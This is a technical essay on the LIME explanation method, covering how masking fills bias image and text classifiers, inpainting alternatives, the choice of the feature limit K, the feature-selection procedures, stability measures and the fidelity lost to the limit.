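The most serious objection to the on/off procedure is that the classifier learns from complete photographs, but LIME tests it on pictures with half their area covered. The change in output may be due to the loss of a region or to the fill that replaced it.

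In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues measured the size of the second effect. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, blacked out more and more of the squares, and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, so it slides small filters across the picture and needs a picture without holes. As the black area grew, its predictions drifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black.

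These mistakes are understandable, since a photograph with a random half of its squares blacked out does look a bit like a crossword, but they are caused by the mask. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias. It appeared even when they blacked out the least conspicuous squares first, and by the time a quarter of the picture was gone, most of ResNet-50's new predictions were unrelated to the original class.

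Jain and colleagues got similar results with other fixed fills: the average colour of the whole dataset, a random colour for each picture and a random colour for each pixel. Using SLIC super-pixels instead of squares did not solve the problem, but using very large squares reduced it. They did not test LIME's default fill, each region's own mean colour, which probably does less damage for the same reason that it hides less.

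The bias also matters outside LIME. In one experiment, people were blacked out of 21,634 photographs to see whether a network would still find the other objects. ResNet-50's list of other objects changed more often than that of a vision transformer with the same areas removed. These changes could easily be mistaken for evidence that ResNet-50 relies on people to recognise, say, a surfboard.

To see how the bias affects explanations, Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different fills, from black and white to pure red and pure green. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked squares under two different colours agreed little more than randomly chosen squares would. Some of that disagreement may be sampling noise, because 1,000 samples are not many for 196 squares, and saturated colours are a harsher test than shades of grey. Even so, an explanation that depends this much on the fill colour gives the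 user little information about the photograph.

They then removed the top-ranked squares and counted how often the prediction changed. For ResNet-50, four rankings did about equally well: its own LIME explanation, one from a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, one from a vision transformer, and a random order. The test also blacks out squares, and if blacking out anything changes the prediction, even a perfect ranking cannot beat a random one. So the experiment shows that the test does not work for this network, but not that LIME's ranking was wrong. The same doubt applies to every deletion score, including Quickshift's low score on scanned documents.

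### Leaving parts out, blurring and retraining

A vision transformer avoids this problem. It cuts the picture into squares, turns each into a token together with its position, and processes the tokens as a set. Because the set can be any size, a program can drop the tokens of a hidden region instead of filling it in. The transformer in the study kept its original prediction even after losing large parts of the picture, and when the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. Its LIME explanation also did clearly better than the other three rankings in the removal test. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives more examples of this contrast, showing masked pictures that ResNet-50 puts into plausible but wrong classes but that transformers still classify correctly when they discard the masked tokens.

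Jain and colleagues also point out that the transformer's explanations are the same for all fill colours, but this is true by construction and isn't evidence of their quality. Part of the improvement comes from the type of network, since blacking out squares harmed the transformer much less than it harmed ResNet-50.

Dropping tokens assumes that the user has access to the model's internals, so the method is no longer model-agnostic. It also assumes that regions line up with the tokens. Jain and colleagues dropped every token that a hidden region touched. With this rule, hiding a region of 16 by 16 pixels that overlaps four tokens of the same size removes four times the region's area.

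Blurring a region instead of painting over it keeps the picture closer to a normal photograph. This reduced the bias in ResNet-50 but did not remove it. The method assumes that blurring destroys whatever the classifier was using, which is doubtful because Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what was in a photograph after blurring all of it. A network that relies on colour or coarse shape would lose very little, so the region would get a low coefficient, just as a patch of sky does when it is filled with the mean colour.

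The remaining option is to train the network on pictures with parts removed, so that such pictures resemble its training data. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the squares blacked out at random. Removing squares then changed its predictions far less often, and its own LIME explanation did better than the other rankings. However, this explains the retrained network, and may not apply to an original that a company has already deployed. Retraining helps most when the people explaining the classifier also build it and can deploy the retrained version.

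### Broken sentences

Deleting words from a text can produce an unrealistic input, just as blacking out squares of a photograph can. For example, "The acting is but the plot is not" does not read like a real film review. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give the most careful version of this objection for text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*.

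Hase and colleagues first reject a simpler version of the argument. Earlier work had claimed that when a model's confidence falls after a deletion, one cannot tell whether the missing information or the strangeness of the input caused the fall. They reply that there is no such ambiguity for a given trained model, because changing the input caused that model's confidence to fall. A model trained on such inputs might behave differently, but it would not be the model being explained.

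In their view, the problem is what people take an explanation to mean. A reader who sees "good" near the top of a list assumes that the model learned from its training data to treat "good" as evidence. But on an input unlike anything in the training data, the output may depend instead on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from. Their example is a model that classifies the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, one replaces it with a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word, and compares the two outputs. The training data never contained a lone mask token, so it did not determine the model's output for one. If "excellent" scores 0.95 and the mask scores 0.5, the word's importance is 0.45. If another random start had led to a score of 0.8 for the mask, the importance would be 0.15, although both models had learned the same thing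 about "excellent".

One defence of LIME is that it correctly shows how deletions change the model's output. I think that defence works for a developer who wants to know exactly that, but fails for nearly everyone else who reads a bar chart of words.

How much a deletion lowers a model's accuracy depends on the method. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, on two tasks: judging the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways and compared the remaining accuracy.

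| Method | What the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | The full text, with the removed tokens blocked from view inside the model | Best or close to it |
| Mask token | A special symbol in place of each removed token | Best or close to it |
| Deletion | A shorter text | Up to 4.7 points below the best (RoBERTa, film reviews) |
| Zero vector | A row of zeros in place of each token's embedding | Up to 10.5 points below the best (BERT, film reviews) |
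| Marginalising | Texts in which a language model has filled the gaps, with the predictions averaged | Often more than 10 points below the best |

LIME deletes words from text by default, which is not the best choice for these models but is far from the worst. Hase and colleagues did not test UNKWORDZ, the string LIME substitutes for a removed word when it treats each word position as a separate feature. UNKWORDZ is not equivalent to a mask token, because the mask token appeared constantly in BERT's first stage of training and UNKWORDZ presumably never appeared in its training at all.

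Accuracy is an imperfect measure of strangeness here. A mask token shows the model where a word is missing, while deletion removes that information, so some of the 4.7 points may reflect lost information rather than damage. Masking also assumes that the model has a mask token, which many text-generating models lack, and that it treats the token as neutral. Blocking attention and dropping image tokens both require access to the model's internals.

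Hase and colleagues prefer to change how the model is trained. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, with the same label. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. After this training, it hardly mattered how they removed the tokens.

The retrained models often looked worse on the usual tests of explanations. On the sentence-pair task, removing the tokens that LIME ranked highest lowered the ordinary model's confidence by 82 points and the retrained model's by 75. Hase and colleagues argue that the larger drop is partly an artefact, since it is easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme with inputs it has never learned to handle. If so, it would be a mistake to choose the ordinary model because it seems easier to explain.

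Training on fragments assumes that the original label still fits them. If only "good" is left of "The plot is not good", the model is trained to label "good" as negative. Over many examples it should become less certain about short fragments, which is reasonable, but this uncertainty comes from the training procedure rather than from real reviews. Larger units need less of this training, because a prompt missing one whole sentence usually still reads like ordinary text.

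### Painting in a plausible background

For images, a neural network can also fill the hole with plausible content. This is called inpainting, and the network is trained to do it by continuing the surroundings into the gap. Agarwal and Nguyen's LIME-G is ordinary LIME with inpainting as the fill. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) replaced LIME-G's inpainting network with a newer one, LaMa, and named the result LILI.

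The motivating example for LILI is a photograph of a sticking plaster, which the classifier labels "band-aid". LIME ranked the plaster first with LILI, but not with any of eight simple fills, including black, the mean colour of the region, the mean colour of its neighbours and the typical colour at the edge of the picture. A plaster is a hard case for simple fills because its colour is close to skin and the classifier can recognise it from its outline. The example is also a single picture, chosen because ordinary LIME fails on it.

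Inpainting can restore the object it was meant to remove. Super-pixels often miss a thin strip along an object's border, and LaMa can use that strip to paint the object back in. In one picture, it restored three rose hips that LILI was supposed to hide. Lindl and colleagues therefore enlarge each hidden region by a few pixels on every side. With this change, LaMa painted leaves or other background instead.

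They compared the three methods on ImageNet photographs with the InceptionV3 network:

| | LIME (mean colour) | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real photographs (lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Crop score, best setting (lower is better) | −1.63 | −1.74 | −1.82 |
| Agreement between repeated runs (1 is perfect) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | 8.7 to 9.2 | 12.1 to 12.6 |

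The first row is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures as a network represents them. LILI's samples are much closer to real photographs than the others, and LIME-G's older inpainting is further away than flat colour. The distance can show that the samples look natural, but it can't show that the evidence has been removed. A fill that restored every hidden object perfectly would get the best score, yet it would be useless for explanation because the evidence would still be in the picture.

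The crop score is a more direct test of explanation quality. To compute it, one cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains the highest-scoring regions, enlarges it and runs the classifier on it. A small rectangle that the classifier still recognises gives a low score. LILI's advantage over LIME is about 0.19, which corresponds to a rectangle 17% smaller at the same probability. This gain is modest, given that scores vary widely across the 100 pictures, and it comes from the best of four enlargement settings. At 8 pixels, LIME-G does better than LILI. The score also favours compact explanations of objects, so a correct explanation that pointed to scattered parts of the background would score badly.

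LILI's runs probably agree less because inpainting fills a hidden region with content that depends on which other regions are hidden, whereas a flat colour looks the same in every sample. Suppose an object covers two regions and LaMa can redraw either half from the other. The object then disappears only when both are hidden, and with a very wide kernel each region gets a coefficient of 0.5. Each region also gets 0.5 with a black fill and a classifier that needs both halves, as in the earlier example of the shape detector. Yet hiding one half of the original picture destroys the prediction with the black fill and leaves it unchanged with inpainting.

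Inpainting relies on the network painting something that is neutral evidence, which depends on what it has learned to paint. LaMa learned from photographs of places and of celebrities' faces. It may be good at continuing a lawn, but there is little reason to trust it with an X-ray, where a plausible-looking shadow could be evidence for a disease. In the text experiments, letting a language model fill the gaps did worst of the five methods, which is another reason for some caution. The language model might replace "good" with "bad", and the model being explained would then react to a word that was not in the original text.

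## The limit K and how the K features are chosen

A photograph cut into 72 super-pixels has 72 coefficients, and a long review has one for every distinct word. LIME shows the reader at most K of them. The argument for such a limit has three steps:

1. People can use only a limited number of features when they read an explanation.
2. Leaving features out makes the surrogate less faithful to the classifier.
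3. K should therefore be small enough for people to use the explanation and large enough to keep it reasonably faithful.

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, it is unreasonable to expect any user to understand it, even one who can inspect every weight. (Later sections examine how much fidelity the limit costs and how many features people can use.)

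The argument does not determine a value for K, and it gives no reason to use the same K for every input. An explanation with K = 10 includes nine words that hardly matter if the prediction depends on a single word, and leaves out most of the evidence if it depends on forty. Ribeiro and colleagues mention that K could vary with the user or the input, but they leave this to future work and use constants. K was 6 when crowd workers compared two classifiers and 10 when they marked words for removal.

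### A hard limit or a price per unit

LIME enforces the limit through the complexity term Ω in its objective:

$$\Omega(g) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g \text{ has at most } K \text{ nonzero coefficients} \\ \infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant term w_0 does not count toward the limit K. Any surrogate with more than K units gets an infinite penalty, so LIME has to find the surrogate with the smallest squared error among those with at most K units.

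A gradual penalty would instead add a fixed amount λ to the loss for each unit used. For example, a photograph is cut into four super-pixels, and the classifier outputs 0.1 when all four are hidden. Region 1 adds 0.4, region 2 adds 0.2, and regions 3 and 4 add 0.1 each, so the output for the intact picture is 0.9. In this example, LIME leaves each region visible with probability one half and weights all samples equally. Dropping a region with contribution w from the surrogate then adds w²/4 to the mean squared error, which is 0.04 for region 1, 0.01 for region 2 and 0.0025 for each of the others. With a penalty of 0.005 per unit, the surrogate keeps regions 1 and 2. For a second photograph, in which six regions contribute 0.15 each, the same penalty keeps all six, because dropping any of them would add about 0.0056.

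With a hard limit of K = 3, both explanations have three regions. The first includes a region that barely matters, and the second omits half of the evidence. But the reader knows the length in advance, and a limit of ten words is easier to understand than a penalty of 0.005 in squared probability.

Finding the best K units is computationally hard. There are about 14 million ways to choose 5 super-pixels out of 72, and about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 words out of 100. A computer that fitted a million regressions per second would need about 200 days to try every choice of 10 words. Ribeiro and colleagues call the exact problem intractable and use an approximation.

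The difficulty comes from correlation between the switches. If they are uncorrelated, as in the four-region example, a region's coefficient is the same whichever other regions are in the regression, and the best K units are those with the largest coefficients. If two switches are correlated, each can partly replace the other, so how useful one is depends on whether the other is already included. Some correlation arises by chance in any finite set of samples. The proximity kernel adds a little, and LIME's sampling rule for text adds a lot because it tends to keep or remove words together.

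### K-LASSO

The approximation that Ribeiro and colleagues propose, K-LASSO, first uses the Lasso to choose K units and then fits their coefficients again without it. The Lasso is a regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients:

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(h_x(z)) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|$$

This penalty shrinks all coefficients and sets the small ones to exactly zero. At a very high λ they are all zero. As λ falls, units enter the model one after another, and the sequence of solutions is the Lasso path. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, describe how an algorithm called least angle regression follows this path:

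1. It starts with all coefficients at zero and calculates the residual, which is the part of the classifier's output that the surrogate does not yet explain.
2. It finds the unit most strongly correlated with the residual and moves that unit's coefficient away from zero.
3. When a second unit has become equally correlated with what is left, it moves both coefficients together, so that the two stay level.
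4. It continues in this way as more units draw level. If a coefficient returns to zero, the unit leaves the model.

K-LASSO stops once K units have entered. In the four-region example, the contributions are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The coefficient of region 1 rises first, from 0 to 0.2. This leaves 0.2 of its contribution unexplained, as much as for region 2, so both coefficients then rise, to 0.3 and 0.1. Each of the four regions then has 0.1 unexplained. When the switches are uncorrelated, the Lasso subtracts the same threshold from every contribution and sets those at or below it to zero, so a threshold of 0.1 gives coefficients of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0.

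For K = 2, LIME keeps regions 1 and 2 and discards the shrunken coefficients. An ordinary least-squares fit on these two regions restores their coefficients to 0.4 and 0.2 and raises R² from 82% to 91%. The table shows the refitted results for each K.

| K | Coefficients after refitting | R² | Surrogate's output for the intact picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 73% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.2 | 91% | 0.80 |
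| 3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 95% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 100% | 0.90 |

The values in the last column are below the classifier's 0.9 unless K is 4. A dropped region is visible in half the samples, so the constant term includes half of its contribution, and the other half is missing from the surrogate's prediction for the full picture. The limit may therefore cause a gap between the two predictions even when the classifier is linear.

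### What the software does by default

Although the original paper describes K-LASSO, the Python package doesn't use the Lasso unless the user asks for it. The LIME documentation lists these options:

| Option | How it chooses the units |
|---|---|
| forward_selection | Adds one unit at a time |
| highest_weights | Fits all d units once and keeps the K with the largest absolute coefficients |
| lasso_path | Follows the Lasso path |
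| none | Keeps all units and ignores K |
| auto (the default) | Uses forward_selection if K is at most 6, and highest_weights otherwise |

By default, the package fits the final coefficients with ridge regression, whichever option the user picks. The manual of the R version, *Package {lime}*, describes the same switch at six features.

Forward selection begins by fitting a separate regression for each unit and keeping the unit with the best fit. It then tries adding each remaining unit to those already chosen, keeps the best, and repeats until it has K units. visualime applies the same procedure to image regions. For 100 units and K = 6, this takes 585 small regressions, and according to the documentation, a large K requires a lot of computation. Choosing the units with the largest coefficients takes a single regression, but it has to estimate all d coefficients, so it needs more samples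 than units. In Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch networks, the user supplies the surrogate, and the number of units depends on the kind of model.

These defaults make it harder to know how the features in a published LIME explanation were chosen. Zhou and colleagues describe the Lasso as often the default solver for LIME, which is true of the original LIME paper but not of the current package. A study that reports "LIME with K = 10" and default settings probably used the ten features with the largest coefficients.

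The switch at six can also surprise users. In Lightrun's *changing the num features parameter in explain instance gives very different results*, a copy of a discussion in the LIME repository, a user raised K from 5 to 10 and expected the original five features plus five less important ones, but got a different list. Another user replied that the lists generally grow one feature at a time as long as K is below 7. That fits the documented rule, because forward selection always keeps its earlier choices and a different procedure replaces it when K goes from 6 to 7. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, because the samples are random.

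None of these procedures helps when a unit affects the prediction but has a linear coefficient of zero. In "The plot is not good", the word "good" affected the prediction, but its coefficient was 0 when all combinations of words were weighted equally. A larger K would not rank it above words that have no effect.

### Limiting the fit or only the display

For text, the default K is 10, and LIME applies it before the final regression. For images, the default is 100,000, which is more regions than a picture is ordinarily divided into, so the regression includes every region. The program limits the number of regions only when it draws the picture, highlighting by default up to five with positive coefficients. A region that counts strongly against the class is therefore not highlighted.

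For images, the software therefore returns the R² of a surrogate the user doesn't see. In the four-region example, the full surrogate has an R² of 100%. The software would report that value (apart from the slight effect of ridge regression) even if the display showed only regions 1 and 2. A surrogate limited to those two regions would have an R² of 91%.

Limiting the fit can also change the coefficients themselves when the switches are correlated. In a long text with a very wide kernel, as explained earlier, each remaining word takes on 1/(K + 2) of every dropped coefficient. Suppose that in a regression on all words of a long review, "dreadful" has a coefficient of −0.30 and "good" has 0.20, while 200 other words have 0.002 each, or 0.40 in total. With K = 2, "dreadful" and "good" each take on a quarter of that 0.40:

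| | "dreadful" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| All words fitted, two displayed | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| Only these two words fitted | −0.20 | 0.30 |

The two rows describe the same classifier and the same samples, but "dreadful" appears to be the most important word in the first and "good" in the second.

With K = 1, even the choice of word depends on the procedure. Fitted alone, "good" would have a coefficient of about 0.23 and "dreadful" only −0.10, because "dreadful" tends to be present when the many mildly positive words are. Forward selection and the Lasso both start with the word that fits best on its own, so they choose "good", while the largest-coefficient rule chooses "dreadful".

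Region switches in image explanations are much less correlated. In the four-region example, LIME's default kernel would give them a correlation of about −0.10, and with K = 1 the coefficient of region 1 would be 0.36 instead of 0.40.

Both rows of the table are correct, but they measure different things. The first gives each word's effect with the other words taken into account, which is closer to what most people read into a bar chart. The second gives the best prediction one can make from these two words alone. If there are many more samples than words, it seems better to fit all the words and shorten only the display. The program could then also show the sum of the hidden coefficients, in a line such as "200 other words: +0.40", so the reader can see that the omitted words together contribute more than either displayed word. When d is close to the number of samples, the full regression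 is too noisy for this, and choosing units during the fit is safer.

### The same K for different numbers of units

When K is 10, an explanation can highlight 20% of an image cut into 50 equal regions, but only 5% of one cut into 200. Suppose a dog fills a fifth of the photograph and every part of it contributes equally to the prediction. The explanation can show the whole dog with 50 regions, but only a quarter of it, perhaps the head and one leg, with 200. K and the segmentation determine the size of the highlighted area, but a reader could easily conclude that the classifier ignores the rest of the dog.

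In text, ten words are half of a sentence with 20 distinct words but only 2% of an article with 500. If the features are sentences, ten of them may cover most of a short document and take much longer to read than ten words. A value of K is therefore hard to interpret unless the author also reports d and, for images, the share of the picture that the displayed regions cover.

### Do two runs choose the same units?

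In the four-region example with K = 3, regions 1 and 2 always appear in the explanation. Regions 3 and 4 contribute equally, so chance differences between the samples determine which of them is included as the third. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because distant samples get little weight, but this weighting cannot break a tie between regions that contribute equally.

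Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, propose two measures of how much repeated explanations of the same input differ. One of them, the Variables Stability Index (VSI), is the number of chosen features that two runs share, divided by K, averaged over all pairs of runs and expressed as a percentage. In the example, two runs share all three regions half the time and two regions otherwise, so the VSI is about 83%. The Jaccard coefficient of the two sets would average 0.75 for the same runs.

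A VSI has to be compared with the value expected by chance. Two random lists of K units out of d share K²/d units on average, which gives a VSI of 100 × K/d. That is 10 when ten words are chosen from 100, and 50 when ten are chosen from 20. If K equals d, the VSI is 100 however noisy the explanation is.

The other measure, the Coefficients Stability Index, calculates a 95% confidence interval for each coefficient in each run and records how often the intervals from two runs overlap. This test is lenient because, if the intervals are accurate, those of two independent runs overlap more than 99% of the time, whether they are narrow or wide. A high value therefore does not mean that the coefficients are close to each other, but a low value does mean that they vary more than expected from the regression's error estimate.

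Visani and colleagues tried both measures on a model that predicts which borrowers will fail to repay, using 56,311 records from Italian financial institutions. They explained each of several predictions ten times, using 7 of the 20 features in each explanation. For one applicant, poor settings for the kernel width and ridge penalty gave a different explanation on every run, while better settings gave consistent ones. They had first reduced the data to 20 features because LIME could not separate important from irrelevant features in a model with 100. Nobody can cut down the features of a text in this way before explaining it, although using larger units reduces d.

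Zhou and colleagues measured the problem with a random forest of 500 trees that they trained to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements. They explained one prediction 100 times, each time with 1,000 samples and K = 5. Only three features appeared in every explanation. In a further 20 runs, the top feature was the same in 61% of pairs of runs.

They also explained a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements taken at 24 points in time, which gives 600 units. Two explanations of the same patient typically shared only one or two of their five features. These experiments use tables and time series, so the exact figures don't apply to words or super-pixels. But a long article can easily have 600 word positions, and the cause of the disagreement is the same. Many units have similar small effects, and only a few can be included.

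The Lasso may add to the problem caused by the randomness of the samples. Zhou and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that it tends to select irrelevant features early on its regularization path.

### Drawing samples until the order settles

The method of Zhou and colleagues, S-LIME, uses a statistical test to decide whether it has enough samples. At each step of the Lasso path, it takes the two units most strongly correlated with the residual and asks whether their order would survive a new set of samples. It accepts the leading unit if

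$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2 s^2}{n}}$$

where ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ measure how strongly each unit is associated with the residual, s² is the estimated variance of the difference for a single sample, n is the number of samples and Z_α depends on the confidence required (1.645 for 95%). If the test fails, S-LIME estimates how many samples would be enough, draws more and starts the path again.

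The number of samples required grows quickly as the gap between two units' contributions shrinks. If region 4 in the example contributed 0.09 instead of 0.10, the formula would require about 2,200 samples to place region 3 ahead of it with 95% confidence. At 0.095, it would take about 8,700. No number of samples is enough to separate an exact tie, so S-LIME needs an upper limit on how many it draws.

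The table shows the average Jaccard coefficient between the top five features of two runs.

| Prediction explained | Units | LIME, 1,000 samples | S-LIME | Most samples S-LIME could draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumour | 30 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 10,000 |
| Sepsis, first patient | 600 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 100,000 |
| Sepsis, second patient | 600 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 100,000 |

S-LIME was clearly more stable, but it could draw 10 to 100 times as many samples, so the comparison does not show whether the test does better than running LIME with the larger number from the start. The test does allow S-LIME to stop early when the order is already clear. S-LIME would be impractical for a large language model at 100,000 runs of the classifier per explanation.

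Stability also doesn't make an explanation correct. For example, a program that returned the same five words for every review would get a perfect VSI. Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear surrogate with a few features may be unsuitable for a recurrent network, however consistent it is, and Visani and colleagues make the same point about their indices.

### Other remedies

Of the 48 variants of LIME that Knab and colleagues list in their survey, 20 address stability. They change different parts of the procedure:

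- *OptiLIME* (2020), by Visani, Bagli and Chesani, looks for the kernel width that gives the most stable explanation while keeping R² acceptable. A wider kernel reduces noise but makes the explanation less local. Zhou and colleagues object that this does not improve stability at any given width.
- *GLIME* (2023) draws its samples close to the original input in the first place, so that LIME does not spend runs of the classifier on samples that it then gives almost no weight.
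- BayLIME uses Bayesian regression, which can combine the samples with prior knowledge about the coefficients.
- SLICE, a method for images, estimates how uncertain the sign of each region's coefficient is and uses this to select regions.
- DLIME replaces random samples with nearby records from the training data. Repeated runs then agree, but Visani and colleagues point out that the approximation can be poor where there are few such records.

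*Green LIME* (2025) chooses LIME's samples using the design of experiments, the branch of statistics concerned with which measurements to take.

Theory offers little help in choosing between these. *GLIME* proves that LIME's coefficients stabilize once the number of samples reaches a bound that contains the factor 2^(4d). For 50 regions, that factor alone is about 10⁶⁰, so the bound is even less practical than the one Garreau and Mardaoui prove for images.

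Published comparisons are not a much better guide. Knab and colleagues found that about half of the variants had no available code. Many papers compare their variant only with the original LIME, and those that include another variant often use S-LIME or BayLIME because code for them is available.

Fixing the random seed only hides the disagreement, since another seed might have put region 4 in place of region 3. It is more informative to draw, say, 10,000 samples once, fit the explanation to all of them, and then split them into ten batches of 1,000 and fit it again to each. The refits take no additional runs of the classifier. A reader can rely on a word's place in the list much more if the word is in the top ten in all ten batches than if it is there in four. The batches exaggerate the instability of the full fit, since each has only a tenth of the samples.

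### Setting K for each input

Knab and colleagues sort the problems of LIME into locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency, with no separate category for the choice of K. Ribeiro and colleagues left choosing a different K for each input to future work, and researchers have studied it much less than stability. But several existing procedures produce explanations whose length depends on the input.

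One of them appears in the original LIME paper as a baseline. It removes the word that contributes most to the predicted class, then the next, and stops when the prediction changes or when it has removed ten words. If deleting "dreadful" turns a negative prediction positive, the explanation is that one word. The rule is easy to interpret, but like leave-one-out, it works poorly when several words can each support the prediction alone. Ribeiro and colleagues found that it missed many of the features that decision trees used.

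A second option is to set a target for R² and use the smallest K that reaches it. With a target of 90%, the four-region picture needs two regions, while a picture in which ten regions contribute equally needs nine. The program should measure R² on new samples, because adding even an irrelevant unit usually raises R² on the samples used for the fit. K also needs a maximum, set by how many features a reader can handle. If R² is still 40% at that maximum, the program should report that no short linear explanation fits.

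The test in S-LIME could also be used to set K, although Zhou and colleagues use it only to decide the number of samples and let the user choose K. The list of features could end just before the first place for which the test cannot distinguish the leading candidates after a reasonable number of samples. In the four-region example, this would give K = 2 and avoid an arbitrary choice between regions 3 and 4. But this rule would end the list too early if the two strongest units were tied, so it would have to admit or reject tied units together.

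Anchors, a later method by the developers of LIME, replaces the list of coefficients with a rule. For a film review, the rule might be that "not" and "bad" together indicate a positive prediction. Anchors evaluates a rule by its precision (how often the prediction stays the same when the rule holds) and its coverage (the share of inputs to which the rule applies). Adding a condition tends to raise precision and lower coverage, so the number of words in the rule depends on the input and the precision required.

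## How much fidelity the limit costs

A surrogate limited to K units can disagree with the classifier for three reasons:

1. The units cannot express what the classifier responds to.
2. The units can express it, but a linear surrogate cannot express how they combine.
3. The limit K excludes units that matter.

Only the third error shrinks as K rises. If an explanation is poor because of one of the other errors, asking for 20 words instead of 10 makes it longer but does little to improve it.

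### Rules that the units cannot express

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the first error with a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". LIME's explanation of such a model depends on how it fills hidden regions. Suppose LIME divides a sepia photograph into 51 equal regions, and the model outputs 1 if more than half of the picture is sepia and 0 otherwise. By default, LIME fills a hidden region with its mean colour, which is still sepia, so the output is 1 for every sample and every coefficient is 0. With a grey fill, the output falls to 0 whenever LIME hides more than half of the regions. Each region then gets the same small positive coefficient, apart from sampling noise, which determines which five regions the display highlights. A reader would look for something special in those five, although the model treats all 51 alike.

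If all samples have equal weight, raising K from five regions to all 51 increases R² for the grey fill from about 0.06 to 0.64. A reader who saw 51 equal coefficients might guess that the model responds to something about the whole picture, but not that it responds to the tone.

Word order causes the same problem in text. Take the headline "Man bites dog" and a classifier that outputs 1 for "unusual" if "man" comes before "dog". Deleting words never reorders the rest, so in LIME's samples the output is 1 exactly when both words are present. A second classifier that outputs 1 whenever both words are present, in any order, would give the same outputs on every sample and therefore get the same explanation and R². The two classifiers give different outputs for "Dog bites man", but LIME never generates that headline. Grouping words into n-grams, as Sokol and Flach suggest, preserves some information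 about order, but it doesn't help here because deleting "man bites" as one unit doesn't reorder anything either.

No fidelity score calculated on LIME's samples can reveal this error. Each 0/1 vector stands for exactly one text or image, so the classifier's output on the samples is always some function of the vector, and a flexible enough surrogate could match it perfectly. Finding the error requires changing the input in a different way, such as swapping the two words or removing the sepia tint, and running the classifier again.

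### Units that only matter together

For the second error, suppose a classifier outputs 1 only if two particular words are both present, and each word remains in half of the samples, independently of the other. The table shows the best linear surrogates with one and two words.

| Words present | Classifier | Surrogate, K = 1 | Surrogate, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Only the first | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
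| Only the second | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

The four rows are equally common, and the classifier's output has a variance of 3/16. The mean squared error is 1/8 with one word and 1/16 with two, so R² is 1/3 at K = 1 and 2/3 at K = 2. A third word has no effect on the output, so its coefficient is 0 and R² stays at 2/3 for any larger K.

The ceiling drops quickly as more words have to be present together. If the classifier needs p particular words, R² is

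$$R^2_K = \frac{K}{2^p - 1} \qquad \text{for } K \le p$$

and does not rise after that. The highest possible value is 43% for three words, 16% for five and 1% for ten.

The fit is even worse if the output is 1 when exactly one of the two words is present. A classifier that treats "not bad" as praise might work like this for the negative class, since "bad" alone is negative, and perhaps "not" alone is too. Each word's effect when the other is present cancels its effect when the other is absent, as happened with "good" in "The plot is not good", so both coefficients are 0 and R² is 0 at every K.

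As with the cat picture, a tighter neighbourhood improves the fit. If each word remains in 90% of the samples instead of half, the highest R² rises to 95% for the classifier that needs both words and to 78% for the classifier that needs exactly one of them. Most samples then lack at most one of the two words, and a linear surrogate can reproduce the effects of single deletions. The explanation stays the same length, but it describes only what happens when a small part of the text is missing.

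### How quickly the error from the limit shrinks

The first two errors are absent if the classifier simply adds up a separate contribution from each unit. If each unit also remains in half of the samples independently, and the contributions w₁, w₂, … are in order of size, then

$$R^2_K = \frac{w_1^2 + \dots + w_K^2}{w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2}$$

The fidelity lost to the limit therefore depends on how unequal the contributions are. The table compares two documents, each with 100 distinct words. In the first, all words contribute equally. In the second, the contributions are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, all with the same sign.

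| K | R², equal contributions | R², falling contributions | Share of the summed contributions shown (falling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 61% | 19% |
| 5 | 5% | 90% | 44% |
| 10 | 10% | 95% | 56% |
| 20 | 20% | 98% | 69% |

In the second document, an explanation with ten words has an R² of 0.95, although the 90 words it omits make up 44% of the total effect. R² squares the contributions, so omitting many small ones lowers it very little. If the 100 words together raise the probability by 0.8, the ten-word surrogate's output for the intact text is too low by about 0.17, an error that a user who sees "R² = 0.95" next to the explanation would hardly expect.

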